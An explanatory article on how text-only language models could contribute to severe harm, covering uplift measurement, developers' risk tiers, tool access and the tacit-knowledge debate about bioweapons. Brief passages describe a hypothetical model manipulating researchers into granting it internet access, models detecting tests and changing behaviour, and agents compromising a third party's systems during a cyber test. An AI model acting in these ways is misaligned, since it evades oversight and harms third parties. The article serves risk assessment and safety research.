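# Dangerous capabilities of language models that act through text alone

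## How a model that only writes can contribute to harm

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train it to predict the next word in a very large collection of writing, then train it further on people's judgements of its answers, so that it tends to produce replies people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the safety document published with GPT-4, briefly describes both stages. The finished model can answer questions, summarise research, write computer code and hold a conversation. Some of its abilities may be dangerous capabilities, meaning that they could contribute materially to severe harm if someone misuses or misdirects the model. Such a capability is text-only when its effect depends on what the model writes and on what people then do with it.

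A model that only writes has no privileged access, meaning permission to act on a system beyond the conversation. It cannot run the program it has written, send the email it has drafted or order the equipment it has listed. Developers can change that by connecting it to other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model from the system a company builds around it. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Each addition brings new affordances, or opportunities to influence the world. The same model may therefore be text-only in one product and not in another.

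### From text to action

A model that only writes can contribute to harm only if someone reads its text and acts on it. The harm may not occur if the model refuses or gets the answer wrong, if the reader doesn't understand or believe the text, or if the action fails for lack of skill, money or materials. The reader can be someone other than the person who requested the text, as when a fraudster requests a letter that only the victim reads.

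The most familiar way a model can contribute to harm is by informing someone who already wants to do it. That person asks how, and the model gives an explanation, a plan or comments on a plan. The person must still carry it out, which for weapons takes a great deal of work. OpenAI treats information as one "ingredient" among several for anyone seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They also need materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licences make hard to get. Wrong instructions can also delay or ruin an attempt. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4's longer answers were more likely to contain inaccuracies, and a novice (a person without practical experience of the task) would struggle to notice them.

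A model can also supply material that a person uses with little or no change, such as a piece of software or a fraudulent message. Using this material takes less skill than following advice, because the model has already done much of the skilled work. A person who cannot write a convincing business letter in a foreign language can still send one. GPT-4, an early example, could use suitable background about a target to draft realistic phishing messages, which commit fraud by impersonating a trusted sender. However, it struggled to identify targets and made poor use of recent information. A person still had to find the background and send the messages.

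Text can also cause harm by changing what readers believe or do, including readers who may have had no harmful intentions. A criminal might use a model to talk people out of their money, or a political group might use one to spread extremist views. Harm can also occur without a malicious user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which products that developers had optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to reason.

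These routes often overlap. A phishing email is material the sender can use, and it is also an attempt to persuade the recipient. A test of how well a model writes such emails doesn't measure whether recipients are persuaded, which the fraud also depends on.

### Capability, propensity and uplift

A model's capabilities are the things it can do, and its propensity for a behaviour is how often it shows that behaviour under given conditions. A model that can write an effective fraud letter but declines 99 out of 100 requests for one has the capability but a low propensity to use it.

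Safety training may make a model less likely to help with harmful requests while leaving much of its ability to do so in place. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, offers some evidence of this. The organisation put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models and reported that 57 per cent of the responses were full refusals. Two of the models were openly downloadable ones with their safety controls removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Compliance does not prove that an answer was useful, but these results show that a refusal rate is a poor measure of a model's underlying ability.

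Researchers can also study propensity on its own. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would attempt to persuade users on harmful topics, not whether the attempts succeeded. A model that tried constantly but persuaded badly would look more dangerous on that test than on a test of persuasive skill.

Neither measure shows uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with a stated alternative. This alternative, called the baseline, is often internet search. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the advantage a model gives a determined user over open documents, search engines and ordinary software. They object that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, usually stops once the harmful text appears. The test then doesn't show whether a person could have used the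 text or found the same information through a search.

Their remedy is to compare at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model on its own, and people with the model. Running the model alone is useful even in a study of human ability, because it shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on a nearly complete answer.

The word "uplift" has no settled use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, reports that organisations define it in contradictory ways. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI safety institute applies the term to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but has used it to mean improvement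 from one version of a model to the next. Tech Against Terrorism uses it in another sense, reporting that around a third of responses gave "usable uplift" beyond what a web search easily finds. That figure comes from rating the responses, not from comparing people who attempted a task with the models to people who attempted it without them.

The term "uplift" also implies an improvement, but an experiment may find none. People who trust a model's wrong answers could even do worse than people who look things up themselves.

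### Measuring uplift

Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 200 people to two groups of 100 and gives everyone the same task. Ten people succeed in the group with only internet search, compared with 20 in the group that also has a model. These numbers are invented, but real studies report their results in the same forms.

Subtraction gives the plainest measure. Twenty per cent minus 10 per cent is a difference of 10 percentage points, or ten more successes for every hundred people who have the model. The risk ratio is the success rate in one group divided by the success rate in the other: 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2. (Statisticians keep the word "risk" even when the outcome is success.)

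The odds ratio compares odds, which are successes divided by failures. Without the model the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.111. With it they are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing 0.25 by 0.111 gives an odds ratio of 2.25. People with the model were twice as likely to succeed, not 2.25 times as likely, though readers often misread the odds ratio that way. The odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal when success is rare, and the difference grows as success becomes more common. If 40 people had succeeded without the model and 80 with it, the risk ratio would still be 2, but the odds ratio would be 6.

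A ratio also doesn't show the size of the change. Going from 1 success in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is a doubling too, and it adds one success per thousand people. Whether that one success matters depends on the task, so a reader needs the underlying rates as well as the ratio. The difference may also be partly due to chance. In the invented experiment, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 20 percentage points, so the apparent doubling could reflect almost no real effect or a much larger one.

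Vaccaro and colleagues favour a ratio as the main measure, dividing performance with the model by performance without it, partly because this allows comparison between studies that score their tasks differently. If nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. They would treat that result as a warning that the model has made a previously incapable person capable. In a small study that warning could be wrong, because zero successes among 100 people is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 per cent.

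### Early tests, and what has changed

Researchers were testing models for text-only dangers before these terms came into general use. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) examined whether extremists could use GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to spread their ideas and recruit. Their centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had already tested its predecessor, GPT-2. That model needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to imitate extremist manifestos, and afterwards it could write in little else but that style. GPT-3 needed only a few short samples of the desired text, and it could switch between styles and ideologies.

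McGuffie and Newhouse took their examples from the first or second attempt to avoid picking the most striking results. They assessed the output against features that earlier research had linked to radicalisation, such as building a strong group identity and giving the impression of a large, active movement. They concluded that unregulated copies of the technology posed a significant risk of large-scale online radicalisation. They had shown that GPT-3 could produce text that resembled posts in extremist forums, but they did not measure its effect on readers. They recommended a survey to find out how believable and effective it would be.

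Extremists' use of AI has since been documented. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. This count does not show what the plotters would have managed without a chatbot, so it does not measure uplift. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, does not expect AI to transform terrorism overnight and thinks it is more likely to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning.

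The same capability can also serve quite different purposes. In VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), Macdonald and Czerwinsky say that jihadists used AI to make religious and symbolic imagery, while the extreme right often used it to make memes that trivialised mass killers. Their examples are images and videos, but the point applies to text as well.

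Evidence about what models write has also improved, though it still doesn't cover how the text affects readers. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), researchers trained a program to detect propaganda and used it on the output of newer models. The models could produce propaganda, often using name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear. Further training made them produce significantly less of it.

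OpenAI's work on GPT-4, published in March 2023, was much broader than the GPT-3 study. More than 50 experts in fields from chemistry to disinformation helped test the model. The company focused on two versions, an early one with minimal safety measures and the one it was about to release. It often used the early version to describe risks, because that version showed the model's capabilities more clearly, before refusal training limited its responses.

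To assess weapons risks, OpenAI's testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to conventional search engines. Research took less time with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. The comparison measured research time, not success at building a weapon. OpenAI judged that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to acquire such a weapon, and noted that its answers were often too vague or impractical to use. The testers also thought GPT-4 could rival human writers of propaganda in many areas, especially with a human editor.

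OpenAI separately reported tests of GPT-4 with added tools. In one set, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, connected GPT-4 to software that let it run code, and found it ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. Assessments of the risk from text alone have changed more since 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have released new models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

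Two months after the GPT-4 document, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities separately from a model's propensity to apply them harmfully, and called the propensity tests "alignment evaluations". By extreme risks they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption. Some of the nine dangerous capabilities they listed can work through text, such as persuasion and giving usable instructions for a weapon, while others require access to outside systems. They also noted that a model doesn't need every skill an attack requires, because the user or other people can supply the rest.

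Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it failed to behave as its developers intended. Good behaviour in tests would not change that classification. The argument for this caution is that no set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. A critic could reply that the rule gives little indication of how likely the harm is, and Shevlane and colleagues accepted that risk depends partly on the world outside the model.

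They also accepted that capability tests can miss things. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could greatly improve its performance. And they raised the possibility that a model might recognise a test and behave well during it. In 2023 this was a worry about future systems. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour to suit, as the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes, so reassuring results are harder to trust.

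## Where text-only risk ends and tool-enabled risk begins

When a company connects its model to a web browser or a laboratory robot, the product can do new things without the model being retrained. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published terms for this change in November 2023. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues used these terms to argue that auditors should examine a system's access to the world as well as its abilities.

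### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

The distinction between text-only and tool-enabled risk starts from a system's affordances, the means it has of affecting the world, such as an internet connection or a robotic arm. Sharkey and colleagues also count a monitor together with the people looking at it, so a chatbot without tools still has an affordance in its readers. Affordances also depend on how many people a system reaches, so releasing a model to the public widens them even if nothing else about the model changes.

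A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. The paper's example is a trained chatbot that is saved on a disk but not running. It can't answer anyone, but it still has the absolute capability to converse. Contextual capabilities are what a system could do with the affordances it has now. A system that could use a browser but has no internet connection has the absolute capability to browse the web, but not the contextual capability.

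A system's reachable capabilities also include whatever it could do after obtaining further affordances from where it is now. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 in 2023, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers, putting the sum outside its contextual capabilities. If it could browse the web, it could find an online calculator and get the answer, so the sum would be within its reachable capabilities.

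They also describe a more worrying hypothetical, in which a very capable future system can only exchange text messages with researchers through a single terminal. If it could manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access, its reachable capabilities would be far larger than its contextual ones. This implies that withholding tools from a sufficiently persuasive model protects people only as long as whoever controls the tools can resist its persuasion.

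Adding a tool does not change a system's absolute capabilities, because these by definition include what the system would do with a browser or a robot, whether or not it has one. Connecting a browser adds some of those behaviours to the system's contextual capabilities. Similarly, a driver who buys a car has not learned anything new about driving, but can now drive to work. Training on a fixed collection of text has the opposite effect. It may greatly increase a model's absolute capabilities, but the model's contextual capabilities stay small during that training because it can only make predictions about the text.

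Connecting a model to a tool does not by itself change the model's absolute capabilities, but developers usually also add a prompt that explains how to use the tool. Sharkey and colleagues treat such prompts as part of the system, along with any database from which the system retrieves text. Changing these parts often changes absolute capabilities, because a model can learn from what it reads. For example, a model with no skill in cyberattacks might gain some if its prompt contained the documentation for attack software.

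Nobody can observe a system's absolute capabilities directly. An evaluator sees only what the system does with the affordances available in the test, which can prove that a behaviour is possible but can't rule one out.

### One harmless task in four settings

A student adds baker's yeast to a flask of sugary broth and leaves it in a warm cabinet overnight. By morning the broth should be cloudy with growing cells, but it is clear. The student asks a model what went wrong.

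A model that can only write text can still help a student work out why a yeast culture failed. It asks how old the yeast was and how hot the broth was when the yeast went in. It suggests that heat may have killed the cells, and recommends stirring a pinch of the same yeast into lukewarm sugar water to see if it foams. The student does all the physical work. Any risk comes from the model's advice, so removing tools wouldn't reduce it. With yeast, the worst outcome is a wasted afternoon, but if the student were working on a weapon, accurate advice would be dangerous.

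With web search, the model can look up the manufacturer's storage instructions and find that this yeast keeps poorly once the packet is open. The student still performs the last step, because a web search can't change what is in the flask. Without search, the model would rely on its training, which might be out of date. But the student could look up the instructions instead, so nearly all the risk from the advice would remain.

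Code execution makes a larger difference. Suppose the cabinet recorded its temperature every ten minutes, and the student uploads the file. The model writes a short program to plot the readings and runs it. The program fails because of how the file records dates, so the model corrects it, runs it again and finds that the cabinet went cold at two in the morning. The model has performed the last step of the analysis, although the student still has to fix the cabinet.

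Writing a program and running it are separate capabilities. A written program is text and does nothing until a computer executes it. Running it can affect the computer and anything connected to it. It also produces results that the model can use to correct its mistakes without waiting for a person. If the model lost the ability to run code, it could still write the program, and a user could run it and paste the error message into the chat. People could also still choose to run harmful code the model had written. But the model could no longer run damaging code before anyone had looked at it.

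That risk is negligible with yeast data but more serious when the task is hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident in which agents (models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps) compromised a third party's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. A model limited to text could have described such an attack but not carried it out.

In the last setting, the model controls the cabinet and a robot that handles liquids. It raises the temperature, starts a fresh culture and checks it every hour, and the student may learn of this only the next morning. The model performs the last step, though somebody had to stock the robot with yeast and broth. A mistake can now go uncorrected all night, and the work no longer requires a skilled person in the room. Disconnecting the equipment would remove both risks. The student would still have the diagnosis and the written procedure,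 and could carry out the procedure by hand as well as their skill allowed.

### Where tools enter OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to meet Californian and European legal requirements, sorts each of several kinds of dangerous capability into three tiers. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, the lowest tier covers models that offer little more than public information or a search engine, or that give experts minor help.

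A model reaches OpenAI's second CBRN tier when it can give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Its examples of such help are detailed information and troubleshooting of the kind a person might get by talking directly to an expert, all of which a model could provide through text alone.

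A model reaches the third and highest CBRN tier if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, which it could do as an adviser, through text alone. The second is that it could complete the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat "without human intervention" if someone connected it to tools and equipment. This tool-enabled capability is what Apollo calls an absolute capability, and a model could have it before anyone had built the laboratory.

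Tools enter earlier in OpenAI's tiers for cyberattacks than in those for CBRN. The lowest cyberattack tier covers help with known methods. The second includes automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, which requires a system that can act. The third explicitly covers a "tool-augmented model" that can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human intervention. A model also reaches this tier if it can devise and execute new attack strategies when given only a general goal. The difference makes practical sense, since connecting a model to a computer is far easier than connecting it to a laboratory that can make a weapon. OpenAI has no comparable tiers yet for harmful manipulation.

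OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, under an older document that uses similar definitions but calls the levels High and Critical. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model reached High for biological and chemical threats and Critical for cyberattacks. All four of OpenAI's in-house tests for the High biological level were written questions, mostly about troubleshooting laboratory work. For the Critical biological level, the company used four prediction tasks based on experimental data, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all of them. The model could run Python code in at least two of these tasks, one of which also supplied specialised biological models.

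The same model therefore called for different precautions in different fields. OpenAI said the Critical cyber finding applied "with the right tools and access". Its earlier *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools and ran its programs in isolated environments. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists these measures alongside stronger protection against theft of the model. Restricting tools limits what a model can do by itself but not what it can explain to someone who asks.

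Sharkey and colleagues recommended auditing every proposed change to a system's affordances. OpenAI has made a weaker commitment for models covered by the EU's AI Act. It will reassess the risks and update its published report if it has reasonable grounds to think the old assessment no longer holds, for example because a new integration materially increases risk. OpenAI itself decides whether an integration materially increases risk.

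### Agents that operate biological design software

Researchers use specialised software to predict how biological molecules behave and to design new ones. Using it usually takes expertise, which is one barrier to misuse. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents might lower that barrier. The study covered seven leading models, three of which anyone can download.

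The researchers first asked the agents to choose suitable software, using 61 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The agents could search the web. When a question named a function, many models scored at or near 80 per cent. When it described a biological design scenario, many scores fell to between 30 and 70 per cent. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the scenario questions may have been harder.

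Lee and colleagues then gave the agents two publicly available programs to operate. Most agents that attempted the tasks could complete them, but few did so every time. Many failures came from a single data-handling mistake or an incorrect assumption. One model often gave up because its computer had no graphics processor, even though its instructions stated that the computer was adequate. Adding more biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help.

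The study may understate what a person working with an agent could achieve, because nobody was there to correct the agent's mistakes. Two of the strongest models also refused many of the riskier tasks or were stopped by content filters, so their ability was largely unmeasured. On the other hand, the researchers had already downloaded the programs and installed the supporting software, which an ordinary user would have had to do. They did no laboratory work and did not test whether any design would function. They also had no human comparison group, so the results do not measure uplift.

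Without tools, the agents could still recommend a program and explain how to use it, but someone else would have to install it, run it and recognise a faulty result. Choosing software is therefore mostly a text-only capability, although RAND tested it with web search. A combined score for "biological capability" would be hard to interpret because it would mix this capability with operating the software, which is tool-enabled.

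The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, has one group of tests for knowledge and another for work that involves planning, writing code and using biological software. On a test of very specialised biological knowledge, the model scored about 68 per cent both with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Additional software doesn't necessarily improve a model's answers when the task is to recall and apply knowledge.

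### Cases that blur the line

Search is the hardest setting to classify. Under Apollo's framework, web access is an affordance, so it widens what the system can do now. But the text that a search retrieves goes into the model's prompt, and a new prompt can change absolute capabilities, so search may also temporarily give the model new ones.

A model that only retrieves pages through a browser changes nothing outside the conversation, and a person still performs the last step, so its risks are close to those of a text-only model with better information. A model that can fill in forms or place orders through the same browser acts on outside systems. "Web access" could describe either product, so an evaluator needs to say which one they tested.

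Another difficulty is that users can carry a model's text into a tool themselves. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) reported an example in *ABC-Bench*, a set of tests for biological agents. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA from a commercial kit, a routine task. The model did not control the robot. A human assistant sent it photographs of the equipment, loaded each program unchanged and copied any error messages back. The model usually corrected an error in one revision, and all three runs produced the intended DNA.

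The model had done worse in a computer simulation of the task, where it could run its own code. Liu and colleagues suggest that it did not always use the simulator to check its work, whereas the assistant kept returning errors until the program ran. Three runs are too few to estimate a success rate, and the experiment required a robot, prepared materials and someone able to handle both. Even so, the assistant did not have to understand or repair the code. For a task like this, having a person run the model's code added a delay and gave that person a chance to stop, but it required little skill.

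The separation between writing text and acting on it gives more protection for some tasks than for others. Copying a program into a computer takes seconds, but following a written laboratory procedure may require practical experience that the reader doesn't have, and text can supply only some of it.

Once a developer makes a chatbot's files public, anyone can download the model and connect it to a code interpreter the same day, regardless of which tools the developer chose to provide. In their tests, Lee and colleagues gave three downloadable models access to Google's search service and the means to run code. On one of the design-software tasks, those models performed about as well as the others, though the task was too simple to reveal a gap between the strongest models. Sharkey and colleagues argued that developers should release such files only after demonstrating that the risks are sufficiently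 small, because a model may be impossible to control once it has spread widely.

Customers can also build their own tools around a model that stays on its developer's computers. The developer can then watch for misuse and withdraw access, which it can't do for a copy running on someone else's machine. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, looking for signs of unauthorised behaviour.

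Despite these cases, evaluators can still distinguish text-only from tool-enabled risk for a particular system doing a particular task, as long as they state what the system could access and who performed the last step. SecureBio does a version of this. It tests models in a form as close as possible to the one the public will use, including their tools, and discloses the configuration used for each test.

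The distinction also helps in choosing safeguards. OpenAI separates malicious people who use a model from a model that takes unauthorised actions itself. Removing a model's tools is a strong defence against unauthorised actions, but a much weaker one against someone who wants instructions, a program to run or a convincing lie, because the model can still write these. Liu and colleagues note that modern models "rarely operate in generation-only mode". A product that includes tools therefore needs protection against both misuse and unauthorised actions, and testing its text alone covers only part of the danger.

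## How technical advice could help someone build a weapon

How much good instructions would help someone build a weapon depends on what else the project requires and how much of that the person already has.

### What advice can and cannot supply

Anyone starting an unfamiliar technical project has to learn the subject, choose an approach, plan the steps and find out why things go wrong. A model can help with all of this in writing. It can explain or translate research articles, turn scattered information into a plan and suggest why an attempt failed.

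Much of the underlying information was public before language models existed. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that websites contradict one another and can't help a reader who gets stuck halfway through. A sufficiently advanced model, it argues, could direct the reader to reliable information and respond to the particular difficulty.

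Troubleshooting may be the most valuable part of technical advice, because written instructions mostly describe work that goes well. But the model depends on what the user reports. A novice who overlooks an important detail won't mention it, and a photograph helps only if it shows the fault.

Text cannot supply materials, equipment or hands-on experience. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) calls access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, though not an absolute one. Some of these barriers are getting lower for reasons unrelated to language models. Anthropic points out that custom-made genetic material has become cheaper and standard laboratory equipment easier to obtain.

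### The same advice in different hands

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, compares a harmful project to climbing a ladder to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how much damage would follow. The rungs are the actor's resources, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and premises. Actors rarely start with none of these, and a model can add some of the ones they lack.

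A novice lacks most of what is needed to build a weapon. Clear explanations might supply some of the missing knowledge, but the novice would still have no laboratory, materials or practical experience. A trained scientist already understands the basics and may work in a suitable laboratory, so advice on a neighbouring specialism might supply the only thing missing. A state can hire specialists in every field it needs, so advice is more likely to speed up its work than to provide knowledge it could not otherwise get.

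CSIS illustrates the point with an experiment in which researchers used specialised AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory work, so Musheno doubts that a novice will soon be able to do anything similar with a dangerous virus. But Musheno thinks AI could strengthen a well-resourced laboratory or a capable insider.

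A project that lacks an essential material cannot succeed, however much its members know, so it can help to think of the chance of success as a product of probabilities. If a novice has a 20 per cent chance of producing a sound plan and a 1 per cent chance of carrying out such a plan, the overall chance of success is 0.20 × 0.01, or 0.2 per cent. If a model raises the chance of a sound plan to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises to 0.6 per cent.

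If a trained scientist has an 80 per cent chance of producing a sound plan and a 30 per cent chance of carrying it out, the overall chance of success is 24 per cent. If the model raises the chance of a sound plan to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to 27 per cent. This gain of 3 percentage points is larger than the novice's 0.4, even though the novice's chance tripled and the scientist's rose by only an eighth. These figures are invented, and they assume that the model improves only the plan.

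The model's total effect also depends on how many people in each group make the attempt. If ten novices tried for every scientist, the model would add more expected successes among the novices (ten times 0.4 is 4) than among the scientists. An evaluator who tests only one group could miss most of the effect. CSIS recommends separate comparisons, with and without a model, for novices, experts, organisations and states.

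### Why developers put biology before nuclear weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gives five criteria for the dangers that the company tracks most closely. There must be a plausible route from the model's capability to the harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be something people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI placed biological and chemical weapons in this group, and gave biology priority in testing because biological weapons could do more harm.

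OpenAI put nuclear weapons in a separate group, for dangers that it studies but doesn't yet track in the same way. Its reasons were that making a working weapon takes a great deal of expertise, which governments keep secret, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. It did not argue that a nuclear weapon would do less harm than a biological one. It also said that nobody could fully study the problem outside a classified setting, and it repeated this reasoning in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. In the meantime, it trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building nuclear weapons and tests whether they do.

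Because fissile material is scarce, good advice would probably seldom lead to a nuclear weapon. Secrecy is less reassuring, because it makes a model less likely to have learned the crucial information but also makes it hard for the company that developed the model to check whether it has. The lack of public test results on nuclear weapons therefore doesn't show that models are no help with them.

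Anthropic gave two reasons for concentrating on biology. The first was that a virus could spread far beyond the original target of an attack. The second was that biotechnology has become cheaper and more standardised, which has weakened material barriers, so lack of information and know-how makes up more of the remaining difficulty for an attacker. Both reasons would also distinguish biological weapons from nuclear ones, though Anthropic did not mention nuclear weapons. It described AI-assisted biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk, and said its staff disagreed about how large the risk was and whether they could estimate it.

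States are the actors most likely to benefit from advice on nuclear weapons. In a 2025 paper cited by CSIS, David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI could lower knowledge barriers for countries that already have scientists, industry or a civilian nuclear programme. AI might also help such a country hide its work, although international inspectors are exploring how to use AI to analyse satellite images and other monitoring data. Tests of whether a novice could build a weapon would not show whether AI could help a state in these ways.

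### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The concern that technical advice could help novices build biological weapons depends partly on how much tacit knowledge the laboratory work requires, which is disputed. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that is hard to put into words and usually learned by doing. If a dangerous project requires a lot of it, a novice with excellent written advice will still fail.

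Olvera, of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that a lack of hands-on skill is a substantial barrier to building a biological weapon. Instructions for most of the relevant work have been public for decades, so Olvera does not think finding them is the hard part. Biologists learn more like plumbers or surgeons, by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. A written procedure may say to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the sample, the equipment and how long the sample has been standing. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to measure out a small amount of liquid properly. Someone working alone might take weeks to learn why an experiment failed, or might never find out.

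These difficulties add up over a long procedure. If a novice got each of ten steps right four times in five, only about one complete attempt in nine would succeed. But a novice who could tell at once that a step had failed and repeat it without starting again would need an average of 12 or 13 tries at individual steps to finish. Recognising a failure can therefore matter more than manual skill, and a model might help with this.

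Olvera's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors and microbiologists. The group sprayed what it believed was a deadly biological agent from a rooftop but harmed nobody, because it had made mistakes at several stages. Since the cult had trained biologists, it probably didn't fail for lack of basic laboratory skill. Olvera attributes the failure to inexperience with the specific work. This suggests that expertise in one part of biology doesn't transfer easily to another, though one group's failure is weak evidence of how often others would fail.

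Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) take the opposite view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They and their co-authors at SecureBio, who report about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that some take days to acquire and others take years.

| Skill | Estimated time to acquire |
|---|---|
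| Basic manual tasks | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is an obstacle for novices, but argue that the simplest route to biological harm requires only basic laboratory skills. Those skills are common. American universities awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer biological systems. Teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Training material is easy to find, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

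Most of those students, however, had teachers and an equipped laboratory, and did not need to hide what they were doing. Their success shows that many people can learn basic laboratory work, but not that a person could learn it alone and in secret. The times in the table are also estimates by experienced scientists, not measurements.

A weak barrier would not necessarily mean that models help much. If a novice can pick up basic skills from existing material in a few weeks, a model may add little to that part of the work. But it would mean that inexperience could not be relied on to stop someone who had obtained good advice. Jia and colleagues left the effect of AI on these barriers to a later article.

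Researchers can test several of these claims with harmless tasks. They can measure how quickly beginners learn basic skills, with and without a supervisor, and whether a model speeds them up. Anthropic ran a small pilot of this kind in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures. It found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. With so few people, that result is weak evidence for SecureBio's view of basic skills, and the pilot didn't test harder ones.

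In a 2025 laboratory trial, models did not significantly improve novices' overall success. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that models had often given wrong advice, and that many participants had begun one practical task with the wrong materials. Some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill may therefore have come from bad advice, which a better model could correct.

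The claim that the simplest dangerous route needs only basic skills is much harder to test. Nobody can safely attempt the route, and publishing the details needed to judge the claim could help an attacker. Experiments with harmless substitutes don't show how closely the substitute resembles the real project, or whether a real attacker would persist through months of failure. OpenAI acknowledges that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

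Machines may eventually make the dispute less important. Olvera expects automated laboratories to do more of the work that now requires human skill, although today's machines need experts to adjust them for each new job. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a recent example, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. People still built and stocked the laboratory, dealt with some of the equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments did not involve living cells or test whether novices could do dangerous work. A model that runs such a laboratory has a tool-enabled capability, so such progress would not make written advice a better substitute for practice.

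### Five cases involving working scientists

Trained scientists already have much of the practical skill that novices lack. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report Anthropic published on 10 September, describes five cases of possible misuse of the company's products by such scientists for biological weapons. Anthropic said it knew of no other private firm that had publicly shared evidence of this kind. It did not name the institutions or countries, or claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

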